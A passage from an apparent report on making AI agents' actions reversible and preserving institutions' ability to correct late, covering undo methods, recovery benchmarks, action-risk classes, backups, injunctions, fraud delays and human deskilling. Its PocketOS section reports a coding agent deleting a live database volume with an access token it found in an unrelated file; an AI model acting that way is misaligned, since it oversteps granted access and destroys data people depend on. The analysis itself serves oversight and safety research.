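Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early proposal for making AI agents' actions reversible. They argued that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code an agent is about to run. An agent could therefore act first, and people could then check the result and undo what they didn't like. Where an action couldn't be undone, *GoEX* proposed limiting the possible damage, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it. It also warned that when feedback comes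 late, more work may already depend on the mistake. The least developed part of the idea is still how long an undo has to stay available.

### One workshop and four ways back

In an invented example, a director asks a firm's agent to organise a workshop for 12 July. On 1 March, the agent sets it up for 12 June by mistake. It does four things:

- It rewrites a shared planning file and drops a page of notes about the guests' needs. The firm keeps daily backups for 30 days.
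- It reserves a conference room. The hotel allows free cancellation until 30 days before the event, which is day 73.
- It pays the hotel 3,000 euros. If the firm cancels in time, the hotel returns all but a 60-euro fee.
- It emails invitations to 40 outside guests. The firm's mail system holds every message for an hour before sending it.

A *saved state* lets a firm restore a missing page. *L3M* (2026) describes a system that automatically saves a file's old contents before an agent's file tool writes to it. But the firm's backup has no effect on a hotel's reservation system. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's own context, which people can always roll back, from the outside world, where reversibility depends on the action. Rolling back only the agent can make things worse, because an agent restored to its state before a payment has no record of having paid and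 may pay again.

A *record of changes* lists the agent's edits, payments and booking numbers. It doesn't reverse anything by itself, but people need it to know what to reverse. Records are much more common than means of recovery. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. They found that 37 clearly described activity records, but only two clearly described recovery. They chose the documents for their technical detail, and unpublished systems may do better.

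A *held effect* gives the cleanest result. If the director spots the wrong date within the hour, the firm deletes the messages before any guest sees them. After that hour the hold is useless. Some effects can't wait, because another customer might take the room while the firm's reservation is on hold.

A *compensating action* amends an effect after it has happened. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, developed the method for database transactions that ran long enough to delay others. They split a long transaction into a sequence of short ones. If the sequence fails partway, the database runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done. For the workshop, the compensating actions would be sending the guests a correction, claiming a refund, making a cancellation and restoring the page. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM prepares such actions for AI agents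 in advance and runs them in reverse order if something fails.

Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* explains that compensation has to fit each application and doesn't necessarily restore the original state. Compensation can also fail, so Microsoft recommends steps that a system can safely repeat. The original saga deals with a sequence that breaks off, but the agent's four steps all succeeded and only the date was wrong. To correct such an error late, the firm has to keep its compensating actions ready long after the task has finished.

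| Step | Error found after 30 minutes | After 20 days | After 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning file | Page restored | Page restored, with later edits to sort out | No clean backup left |
| Room | Cancelled free | Cancelled free | Too late to cancel free |
| Payment | 2,940 euros back | 2,940 euros back | Nothing back |
| Invitations | Never sent | Correction sent, but some guests have booked trains | Correction sent, but more guests have booked trains |

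Each step can be undone only for a limited time, and the firm can undo the whole task only until the shortest of these limits, one hour, runs out. The firm could extend that limit by holding email longer, but not by keeping backups longer.

### How well agents recover in tests

Compensation requires knowing which actions took effect. Suppose the hotel receives the 3,000 euros, but the connection drops before the agent gets a confirmation. The agent cannot distinguish this from a failed payment, and if it tries again, the firm pays twice. The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, an identifier attached to a request so that the hotel's system can recognise a repeat and ignore it.

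*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 12 business tasks, running each trial once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The agents succeeded in 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. Where the normal run had succeeded, they recovered from the lost confirmation in only 46.7 per cent of trials. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an effect in 53 per cent of trials.

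Keys fully solved the problem where the receiving system supported them. For wire transfers, recovery rose from 65 to 100 per cent. But only three of the 12 tasks had this support, so the share with duplicates across all tasks fell only to 45 per cent. A journal on the agent's side hardly helped, because it couldn't show whether the receiving system had acted.

The main study used two small open models. Larger ones may recover more often, although tests with commercial models showed a similar gap. Intelligence alone can't close the gap, because no model can deduce from a dropped connection whether the money was transferred. Someone has to build a way to query the hotel's system.

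Sah and colleagues caused the failures deliberately. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for failures that occurred on their own in recorded runs of AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents carry out tasks by writing code. They sampled cases where the code crashed after apparently making some changes. They could confirm the changes and judge what followed in 143 cases, and the agent did harm while recovering in 30 of these. Weighted to represent all the recorded failures, the rate is about 25 per cent (95 per cent interval 16 to 34).

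Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something already done. In others, agents bought the wrong product or emptied a shopping cart that had been full before the task began. The damage remained at the end of the run in 49 of the 51 harmful recoveries in the whole sample, which includes some where the earlier changes were unconfirmed. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved one shopping app and more than half came from one model, so the rate may not apply to other work.

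Trofimov and Novikov also let a model choose its own idempotency keys in a pilot with 17 cases. The model gave the same operation a new key on the second attempt, so the key couldn't identify the repeat. They conclude that safe recovery can't rely on the model's identifiers alone. A key based on the content of a request has the opposite weakness, because it may block a second purchase that the user wants.

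Better supporting software around the agent seems to help. *Atomix* (2026) reports a test of its own system, which retries failed calls, compensates for completed ones and filters out duplicates. At a fault rate of 30 per cent, the system finished 57 per cent of tasks without leftover effects, compared with at most 7 per cent for several alternatives, including a saga. Each figure is based on only 30 tasks.

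All of these tests concern recovery during or just after a task. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found rollback mechanisms in 27 of 435 works and no measurements of recovery. There is still little direct evidence about undoing an agent's work three months later.

### Sorting actions before they happen

An agent's software can request permission before any action that people can't undo, if those actions are identified in advance. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes of action for this purpose. The examples below apply these classes to the workshop.

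| Class | What people can do afterwards | Example | Asks the user by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Looking up room prices | No |
| R1, restorable | Restore the saved state themselves, before any outsider has seen or used the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | No |
| R2, compensable | Reach an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Reserving a room with free cancellation | Yes |
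| R3, hard to recover | Recover only through another person, an outside process or effort without a clear limit | Changing who can open the planning file | Yes |
| R4, irreversible | Neither recall nor compensate | Emailing the guests | Yes |

For R0 and R1 actions, the system adds no question of its own, but any rules the user has already set still apply. An organisation can change these defaults. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a somewhat different policy, which allows R2 actions within a pre-approved budget and never lets an agent take an R4 action without explicit permission.

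The software classifies a call by looking up the tool in a register. Each tool starts with the class of its broadest possible effect. Rules about the details of a call can then lower the class, so a preview of an edit counts as R0 while the edit itself doesn't. If a call has several effects, the most serious one determines its class. A tool the software doesn't recognise counts as R4, unless a trusted description of it supports a lower class. An organisation can lower an action to R1 by saving the earlier state first, but it can never lower the class of an action that discloses information.

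The register covers 536 tools, with 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. The software followed its own rules in all 738 checks, but those checks did not test whether the rules are right. With AI assistance, Sufi also rated 148 of the tools, and his ratings matched the register's for only 75. He moved 30 of the 31 tools labelled restorable to a higher class. This is a weak test because he had seen the AI's suggestions and approved most of them in batches. It still suggests that the "restorable" label should not be trusted until someone has actually carried out a restoration.

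Other tests show that a tool's name is a poor guide to whether its actions can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in two browsers but not in a third, and none of the three could restore text from a richer editor.

Shi and DiFranzo also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 of these, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The software would have asked the user before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that asks before any change would have caught 18. The software would have caught the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In ordinary runs, it would have asked the user about 1.6 times per run, slightly more than the simpler rule. Shi and DiFranzo warn that people who are constantly asked for approval start to give it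 without looking.

Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that the register is accurate, that recovery works reliably in general, or that using the classes reduces harm in practice. Their classifier doesn't make backups or restore anything, so the organisation has to do both.

### The PocketOS database

The nine-second database deletion in Wang and colleagues' list of incidents happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. The founder describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane). The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. To do so, it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses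 and didn't know the token also allowed deletions.

The backups PocketOS could see were in the same volume and disappeared with it. The newest copy the company could still use was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars whose reservations no longer existed, and Crane spent the day helping rental firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

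Three days after the deletion, the hosting company, Railway, recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), explains that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. PocketOS's data probably survived in these backups, because a customer's request to delete a volume didn't affect them.

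Railway already had a better protection, but only for volumes deleted through its website. It waited 48 hours before carrying out those deletions, which gave people time to change their minds. When a program such as an AI agent sent the same request directly, Railway deleted the volume at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour wait to direct requests and delayed the deletion of backups too.

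### How long copies have to last

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes because a missing database is hard to overlook. A missing page of notes may go unnoticed for months, in which case a 48-hour wait would not protect it. How long an organisation should keep its copies therefore depends on how long its least noticeable errors take to discover.

Let *R* be the full reaction time, from the error to the finished repair, and let *b* be the time between backups. The last clean copy may already be *b* old when the error happens. By the time people have finished using it, it may be *R + b* old, so the organisation must keep each copy for at least

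R + b

The Medicare breach gives realistic delays, although OpenAI found no sign that its agent had deleted anything there. Suppose an agent had corrupted a table of figures and the agency had learned of it 84 days later. With daily backups kept for 30 days, the oldest remaining copy would date from day 54 and, like every later copy, would contain the corrupted table. Even if OpenAI had warned the agency on day 54, when it recorded the breach, the oldest copy would have dated from day 24 and would also have been corrupted. If the agency learned of the corruption on day 84, then needed ten days to decide and two to restore the table, *R* would be 96 days and it would have to keep daily copies for 97.

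Meeting the rule takes less storage if somebody who suspects an error immediately stops the deletion of old copies, before anyone knows what went wrong or what to do about it. Routine storage then only has to cover the time it takes to detect an error, 85 days in this example, because the old copies remain available however long the decision and the repair take.

Keeping fewer old copies also saves money. A firm might keep daily copies for a month and monthly ones for a year, about 42 copies instead of 365. But if an error is found after 84 days, the last clean copy may date from up to a month before the error, and restoring it would also lose the good work done in between. Staff can recover that work if they have a record of changes, by starting from the old copy and repeating every change except the agent's. This works only if the record goes back as far as the copy, so the same rule applies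 to records. Refunding Robodebt's victims in 2020 required records of payments from years earlier.

A backup is useful only if somebody can restore it. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata), the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes a similar deletion, after which Amazon's cloud service took 24 hours to recover a backup he could no longer see. Every night, a program now builds a new database from his latest backup and checks that it can read the data.

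The rule also covers everything else a correction needs, including passwords, booking numbers and someone with the authority to order the reversal. The firm in the workshop example can keep its own backups for longer, but it cannot extend the hotel's deadline. It could have looked for a room with a later deadline, and paying slightly more for one might have been worthwhile if the firm usually takes three months to notice a mistake.

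Waghmare and Sufi's classes don't establish how long a saved copy needs to last. An organisation that saves a copy to lower an action's class to R1 must declare how long it will keep that copy, but Waghmare and Sufi didn't test what happens after it expires. An edit whose only saved copy lasts 30 days can be undone on day 29 but may be irreversible on day 31. A class should therefore come with an expiry date, which people could compare with how long they take to react.

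### What saved copies can't bring back

As with the Medicare files, no backup can make people forget what they have read, so Waghmare and Sufi put disclosure to outsiders in R4 even if the sender can delete the message later. People can sometimes make leaked information useless, for instance by changing a password, but a diagnosis stays true. The only ways to protect a diagnosis are to hold the message back or never give the agent access to the diagnosis.

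Restoring an old state can also erase good work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, added a later change by somebody else, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved file erased the later change every time. A *three-way merge* instead compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one to remove only the agent's edit. It preserved the later change when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

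A careless undo can even remove the wrong person's work. In another of their tests, an agent saved a change to a shared project, and then a colleague saved one too. The command that undoes the latest change removed the colleague's change and left the agent's in place.

Restoring one system can also leave its records inconsistent with those in other systems. While PocketOS was running on its three-month-old copy, both its database and Stripe, the payment company, were working properly, but Stripe was still billing the newest customers for accounts that the database didn't contain.

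Finally, people may undo every action without undoing their combined effect. Waghmare and Sufi address one simple case, in which an agent reads a confidential file and then sends a message. This may leak the file, even if each step looks harmless. Their software therefore treats a message as R4 once the agent has read any data, unless the organisation has approved the recipient in advance.

That check follows one agent through one session, so it wouldn't have helped in the valley. Cancelling all 4,000 households' orders there could not have reopened the bankrupt dealer.

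Even if the dealer had survived, the households couldn't all have gone back to it at once. Its five lorries each served 20 households a day, so reaching everyone would have taken 40 days. In winter, somebody would have had to decide which homes got oil first.

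## Whether institutions can keep the power to correct late

A correct decision can come to nothing for several reasons, and a shortage of lorries is only one of them. For the valley to return to its local dealer after a long delay, four things would have to survive:

- Somebody, such as the council, still has the authority to redirect the orders.
- There is still a dealer to go back to.
- The dealer still has people who can run the depot and drive the lorries.
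- The town has some leverage over the warehouse, which has gained 4,000 customers and may fight to keep them.

Institutions can protect all of these in advance, but this costs money and they can't do it for everything. Courts already have a way to pick out the cases where waiting would do lasting damage, and other institutions need one too.

### How courts sort urgent cases

A lawsuit can take years, and by then the defendant may have caused harm that no judgment can undo. US courts can therefore issue a *preliminary injunction*, an order that binds the defendant until the trial. Under the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the applicant must show that it is likely to win at trial, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest.

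*An Empirical Look at Preliminary Injunctions* (2017) explains that harm is irreparable if no other remedy would be adequate, and that the usual other remedy is money. Lost money therefore usually isn't irreparable harm, because the court can order the losing party to pay it back. The valley's overcharged households would probably have had to wait for a trial. The dealer would have had a better chance of getting an injunction before then, since courts often accept that the destruction of a business is irreparable.

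In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off southern California because, they said, the sonar injured whales and other marine mammals. The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong case needed to show only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court required such harm to be likely. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, favored a sliding scale, under which a very strong case would make up for a lower likelihood of harm.

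The difference matters most for rare disasters. Suppose one project has a 10 per cent chance of doing irreparable harm worth 1,000, and another has a 90 per cent chance of doing harm worth 50. The first has the higher expected harm, 100 compared with 45, but only the second meets the Court's standard.

The environmental groups also lost because the Court held that the Navy's need for realistic training would outweigh even a likely irreparable injury. It added that the Navy didn't have to wait until it could no longer train enough forces, because by then it might be too late. As with the delayed medical treatment, both choices risked something irreversible.

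Judge Richard Posner expressed the cost of a wrong order in a formula in 1986. A court should grant the order if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

*P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *Hp* is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses the order, and *Hd* is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants it. If *P* is 0.4, *Hp* is 100 and *Hd* is 50, the expected harm is 40 (0.4 × 100) from refusing and 30 (0.6 × 50) from granting, so the court should grant the order.

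If the court wrongly believes that money could repair 80 of the plaintiff's 100 in harm, it puts the expected loss from refusing at 8 and refuses. That mistake adds 10 to the expected loss. The opposite mistake can be worse. If only 20 of the harm is irreparable and the court treats all 100 that way, it grants an order with an expected loss of 30 when refusing would have meant a loss of 8, a difference of 22. Treating all harm as irreversible is therefore not a safe default. To limit the damage from wrong orders, federal courts generally require the plaintiff to put up security, from which they can compensate the defendant.

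Classifying a harm as reversible can be correct for each person affected but wrong for the institution as a whole. A judge in the USAID case came to doubt that the employees faced irreparable harm, and an employee who wrongly loses a job can receive back pay. But back pay doesn't reassemble an agency whose staff have scattered. Courts do consider the public interest, but they mainly examine the harm to whoever is suing, so they could easily miss lasting damage to an institution when each person's loss can be compensated.

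### Waiting periods before large transfers

A waiting period keeps money within reach while somebody checks the transfer. South Korean cryptocurrency exchanges voluntarily introduced one in 2019. New customers had to wait 72 hours after depositing money before they could move cryptocurrency elsewhere, which gave victims of telephone fraud time to report it. Three exchanges suspended the delay in the second half of 2024, partly for their customers' convenience. Transfers of victims' money then rose sharply, and in May 2025 the exchanges planned to bring the delay back, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb and Other Exchanges Resume Withdrawal Delay System*. A bank that had worked with one of them, Bithumb, also linked a rise in suspended payments to the end of the delay, according to the same newspaper's *49,012 Cases Last Year, Up 47% from 2021*. The timing suggests that the delay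 had been working, though telephone fraud may have been growing anyway.

Its main weakness was its exemptions. Some exchanges let customers skip the delay once they had traded often enough, so fraudsters traded until they qualified. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, citing official data, reports that over one four-month period, exempt accounts were involved in 1,490 of 2,526 fraud cases and accounted for 170.5 billion of the 225.7 billion won lost. The average loss per case was about 114 million won in exempt accounts and 53 million in the others.

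Singapore's banks chose a rule based on the transfer rather than the customer. Since October 2025, they have held or rejected transfers that would take more than half the balance out of an account within 24 hours, if the account holds at least 50,000 Singapore dollars (Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025*). A thief could still take 49 per cent, wait a little over a day and take 49 per cent of the rest, or almost three quarters of the money in total. The banks have other checks that might catch this. Honest customers have also complained. According to Fintech News Singapore, one objected to a hold on a transfer to their own account at another bank.

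Like the hosting company's 48-hour wait before deletions, these delays help only people who notice the problem in time. British banks may now take up to 72 extra hours to investigate a suspicious payment, according to the UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*. But victims of romance scams make about ten payments on average before they realise they are being cheated, according to figures in LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year*. If they pay once a month, a three-day delay can save only the last payment. The lag also makes it hard to tell whether British fraud is rising. Losses fell when counted by the date of the transfer, but rose 19 per cent when counted by the date the bank closed the claim.

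Fraud can also move to channels that have no delay. In Estonia, where banks recently gained the right to suspend suspicious payments, fraud through cash withdrawals has grown (ERR News' *Estonia allows banks to suspend suspicious payments to combat internet fraud*). The banks had barely begun to use the new right, so it can't have caused much of this growth, but it won't stop this kind of fraud either. A delay on bank transfers would similarly not cover the other ways AI agents can move value, such as cryptocurrency or signed contracts.

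### Expiry dates on delegated powers

An expiry date shifts the task of passing a law from people who want to end a power to people who want to keep it. Suppose a repeal needs the agreement of two houses of parliament and a president, and each independently favours ending the power with probability 0.3. All three agree to repeal it in about 3 per cent of cases. If the power instead expires unless all three agree to renew it, it ends in about 66 per cent of cases.

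After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, including section 215, which let investigators demand business records. In 2006, Congress made 14 of the provisions permanent and gave section 215 a new date, which it then extended several times. During those years the National Security Agency was using the section to collect phone records in bulk, which the public learned only in 2013. The next expiry date, in June 2015, gave critics a chance to change the law. The section lapsed for a day, and Congress then renewed it with a ban on bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020 when the two houses couldn't agree on how to renew it.

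The expiry date forced a correction, but only after people knew what was wrong. Until then, it mostly led to renewals. An expiry date adds little protection if nobody investigates how officials are using the power before the next vote on renewing it.

A time limit on AI agents' authority is also useful only if the old arrangement can take over when the limit is reached. Suppose a city authorizes AI agents to pay housing benefit for three years and dismisses its clerks in the first year. Letting the authority lapse would then stop the payments, so the council will probably renew it, regardless of what it has learned about the agents.

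### Rights to leave and take data along

Collingridge wanted people to keep alternatives open, and a right to switch supplier is one way to do that. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers of cloud services move their data and applications to another provider. A provider may require up to two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the move. From January 2027 it may not charge for the switch. In early 2024, the three largest American providers dropped their fees for customers who leave, and Amazon referred to the act when it did so.

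It is still unclear whether more customers will switch cloud providers. In 2025 the UK's competition authority found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers did so each year. Fees were only one obstacle, since a program that relies on one provider's tools often needs rewriting to work with another's. AI systems add a further obstacle, because a firm can export its files from a supplier, but its staff would have to learn how the new supplier's agents behave.

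The legal periods also add to reaction time. If a provider uses all of them, a customer who decides to leave needs about three months to do so, but the valley's dealer could survive only 35 days.

The biggest limitation of a switching right is that it protects one customer against one supplier. If all the suppliers offer similar AI, switching doesn't bring back the people who used to do the work.

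### Keeping people who can do the work

In March 2019, ransomware locked computers across the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. Many plants switched to manual operation, using printed instructions and, in some places, help from retired workers who remembered the older methods. The company still lost tens of millions of dollars, but it kept much of its production going and refused to pay the ransom. A working fallback thus gives an institution leverage by making it easier to refuse a demand.

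A fallback that depends on retired workers will eventually disappear. To maintain one, an organisation has to keep training people and letting them practise, though it doesn't need to keep its whole staff. Suppose the city once had 200 benefit clerks and keeps 20, who handle real cases without AI. If it has to switch off its agents, those 20 can deal with only the most urgent tenth of the work. But if each clerk can train two recruits in three months, and the recruits can then do the same, the city has 60 clerks after three months and 180 after six. With no clerks left, it would be in the same position as the ministry whose last experts have retired.

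Drills also have to train the right skills. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), research on aviation found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do. An announced hour of flying by hand would so train the skill that needs it least. A more useful drill would start with an unexplained fault, and the city's clerks could likewise start with a case the agents got wrong.

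### What happens to skills when AI helps

The best-known evidence on skills lost through AI comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Endoscopists examine the colon with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during some examinations. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the study by Budzyń and colleagues, which compared only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the AI arrived and 648 in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5).

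The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The second group included more men, but that should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas. More seriously, the study didn't report how long the endoscopists spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also notes that two other measures did not decline significantly, and finds this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. One of these, the average number of adenomas per examination, did fall by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study may have been too small to confirm the decline. The other, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

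Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens after AI is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

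| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it for other patients | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it arrived. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may disappear once people stop using AI. That would be good news for late correction, but the trial can't confirm it because nobody measured unassisted detection while the AI was in use. The Norwegian endoscopists' skills may have declined and recovered, or never declined.

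There are other reasons for caution. The experienced endoscopists in Norway found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a moderate lasting loss. Their odds of finding a polyp fell by 7 per cent, with an interval from a fall of 24 per cent to a rise of 12 per cent. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 per cent, with an interval of 11 to 47 per cent. Some of the less experienced endoscopists performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

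AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better examinations, though the study included only six endoscopists.

Randomised experiments outside medicine give stronger evidence of causation but cover much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension. Those who had AI help did better at first, but after losing it they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study in which students who practised with GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions scored 17 per cent lower on an unassisted exam. The two papers differ on whether a version that gave hints but no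 answers removed the harm or only reduced it.

Such losses are easy to overlook while the AI is available. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people's results with AI consistently overstated how well they would do without it. An organisation that tracks only the combined output of its staff and AI would therefore miss the losses. Regular drills without AI would reveal them, which may be as valuable as the practice itself.

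None of these studies shows what happens when AI takes over a whole job for years. The endoscopists still held the instrument and searched the colon themselves, whereas the city's former clerks would no longer handle any cases.

### Why schools and firms keep too little

An organisation that knows all this may still let the capacity go. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems as a stock, *z*, between 0 and 1. People maintain it by searching, testing and correcting errors themselves. If *s* is the amount of such activity, then in Battu's main example

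dz/dt = 4 s z² (1 − z) − (1 − s) z

The first term is learning and the second is decay. AI that simply supplies answers reduces *s*. With the intensity of AI use, *a*, running from 0 to 1, Battu's example has

s = 0.85 − 0.6 a

| Intensity of AI use (a) | Where capacity settles if it starts high | Minimum from which it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
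| 0.6 | 0 | No recovery |

The high level of capacity disappears when *a* passes about 0.58. If capacity then falls to 0.2 and people cut AI use back to 0.5, capacity keeps falling, because it needs to be above 0.29 to recover at that level of use. Cutting AI use to 0.3 would let it recover. If capacity is below 0.05, people have to retrain before it can recover, even if they give up AI entirely.

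The numbers are illustrative, and the point of no return follows from Battu's assumption that people rebuild a skill more easily when more of it is left, because learners need mentors and established routines. This assumption is why *z* is squared in the first term. Battu notes that recovery would be smooth if the returns to rebuilding were sufficiently different. The assumption seems reasonable for the city's clerks, who need somebody to train them, and less so for skills that people can learn alone from books.

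As in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt too much AI because part of the cost falls on others. Here the cost is the lost future value of workers' skills, some of which would have gone to other employers and the public. Battu doesn't conclude that firms should use weaker AI. A system that asks a doctor for a diagnosis before revealing its own could increase *s* and strengthen the doctor's skill.

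*Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) finds a similar problem in schools. A school can see which skills AI makes easier to teach, but not which skills employers will later pay less for because of AI. If these are largely the same skills, the school spends too much time on work that AI is about to take over. The mismatch grows as AI spreads. The school also neglects things it doesn't measure, such as persistence, which students develop by struggling with problems that AI would make easier.

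Peterson's evidence that the same skills are affected is thin. Twenty educators rated how much AI would help with teaching 90 skills, and their ratings correlated moderately (0.38) with a language model's ranking of how replaceable each skill is.

The two papers also have conflicting implications for fallback capacity. Peterson's well-informed school would spend less time teaching skills that AI has, because those skills will earn graduates less. But a country that wants to be able to manage without AI needs some people with those skills. Wages won't attract people to learn them, so somebody has to fund that capacity.

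### Protecting human influence against competition

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some of the money could come from a progressive tax on AI revenue, part of which would subsidise human participation in key sectors. Governments would also require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems' ownership of assets. To detect the problem early, researchers would measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These measurements could have warned the citizens in the yearly transfer example.

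Other proposals would strengthen people's influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures and through laws and official decisions that people can understand without AI. Kulveit and colleagues don't think more voting alone is enough, because AI could also shape the culture in which voters form their opinions. They call for research on how to keep a whole system of institutions aligned with people, and acknowledge that nobody has yet convincingly described what success would look like.

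The main objection is that keeping a costly fallback puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose a fallback costs 2 million euros a year, and without it the firm has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing 30 million to an AI failure. The expected loss is 1.5 million a year, so the firm saves money by dropping the fallback. If the failure would also cost its customers and neighbours 20 million, the total expected loss is 2.5 million and the fallback is worth keeping. But a firm that keeps it voluntarily has higher costs than rivals that don't. The 2.5 million is an underestimate if the rivals use the same AI, because they would fail at the same time and couldn't serve the firm's customers.

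Within one country, a common rule or a subsidy of just over €500,000 a year would solve this. The Korean exchanges seem to have needed something similar, since each could please its customers by dropping the delay while banks and victims bore much of the cost. Countries have no common government to impose such a rule on them. Kulveit and colleagues concede that limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, given the incentive to evade them.

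This objection applies less to fallback capacity than to a ban on AI. The city can let agents handle nearly all its cases and still employ 20 clerks, at a tenth of the old wage bill. A rival city that dismissed all its clerks would gain little by comparison. But 20 clerks can't threaten to stop the city by striking. A small reserve can restore a service after a late decision to switch off the agents, but it gives people very little power to force that decision.
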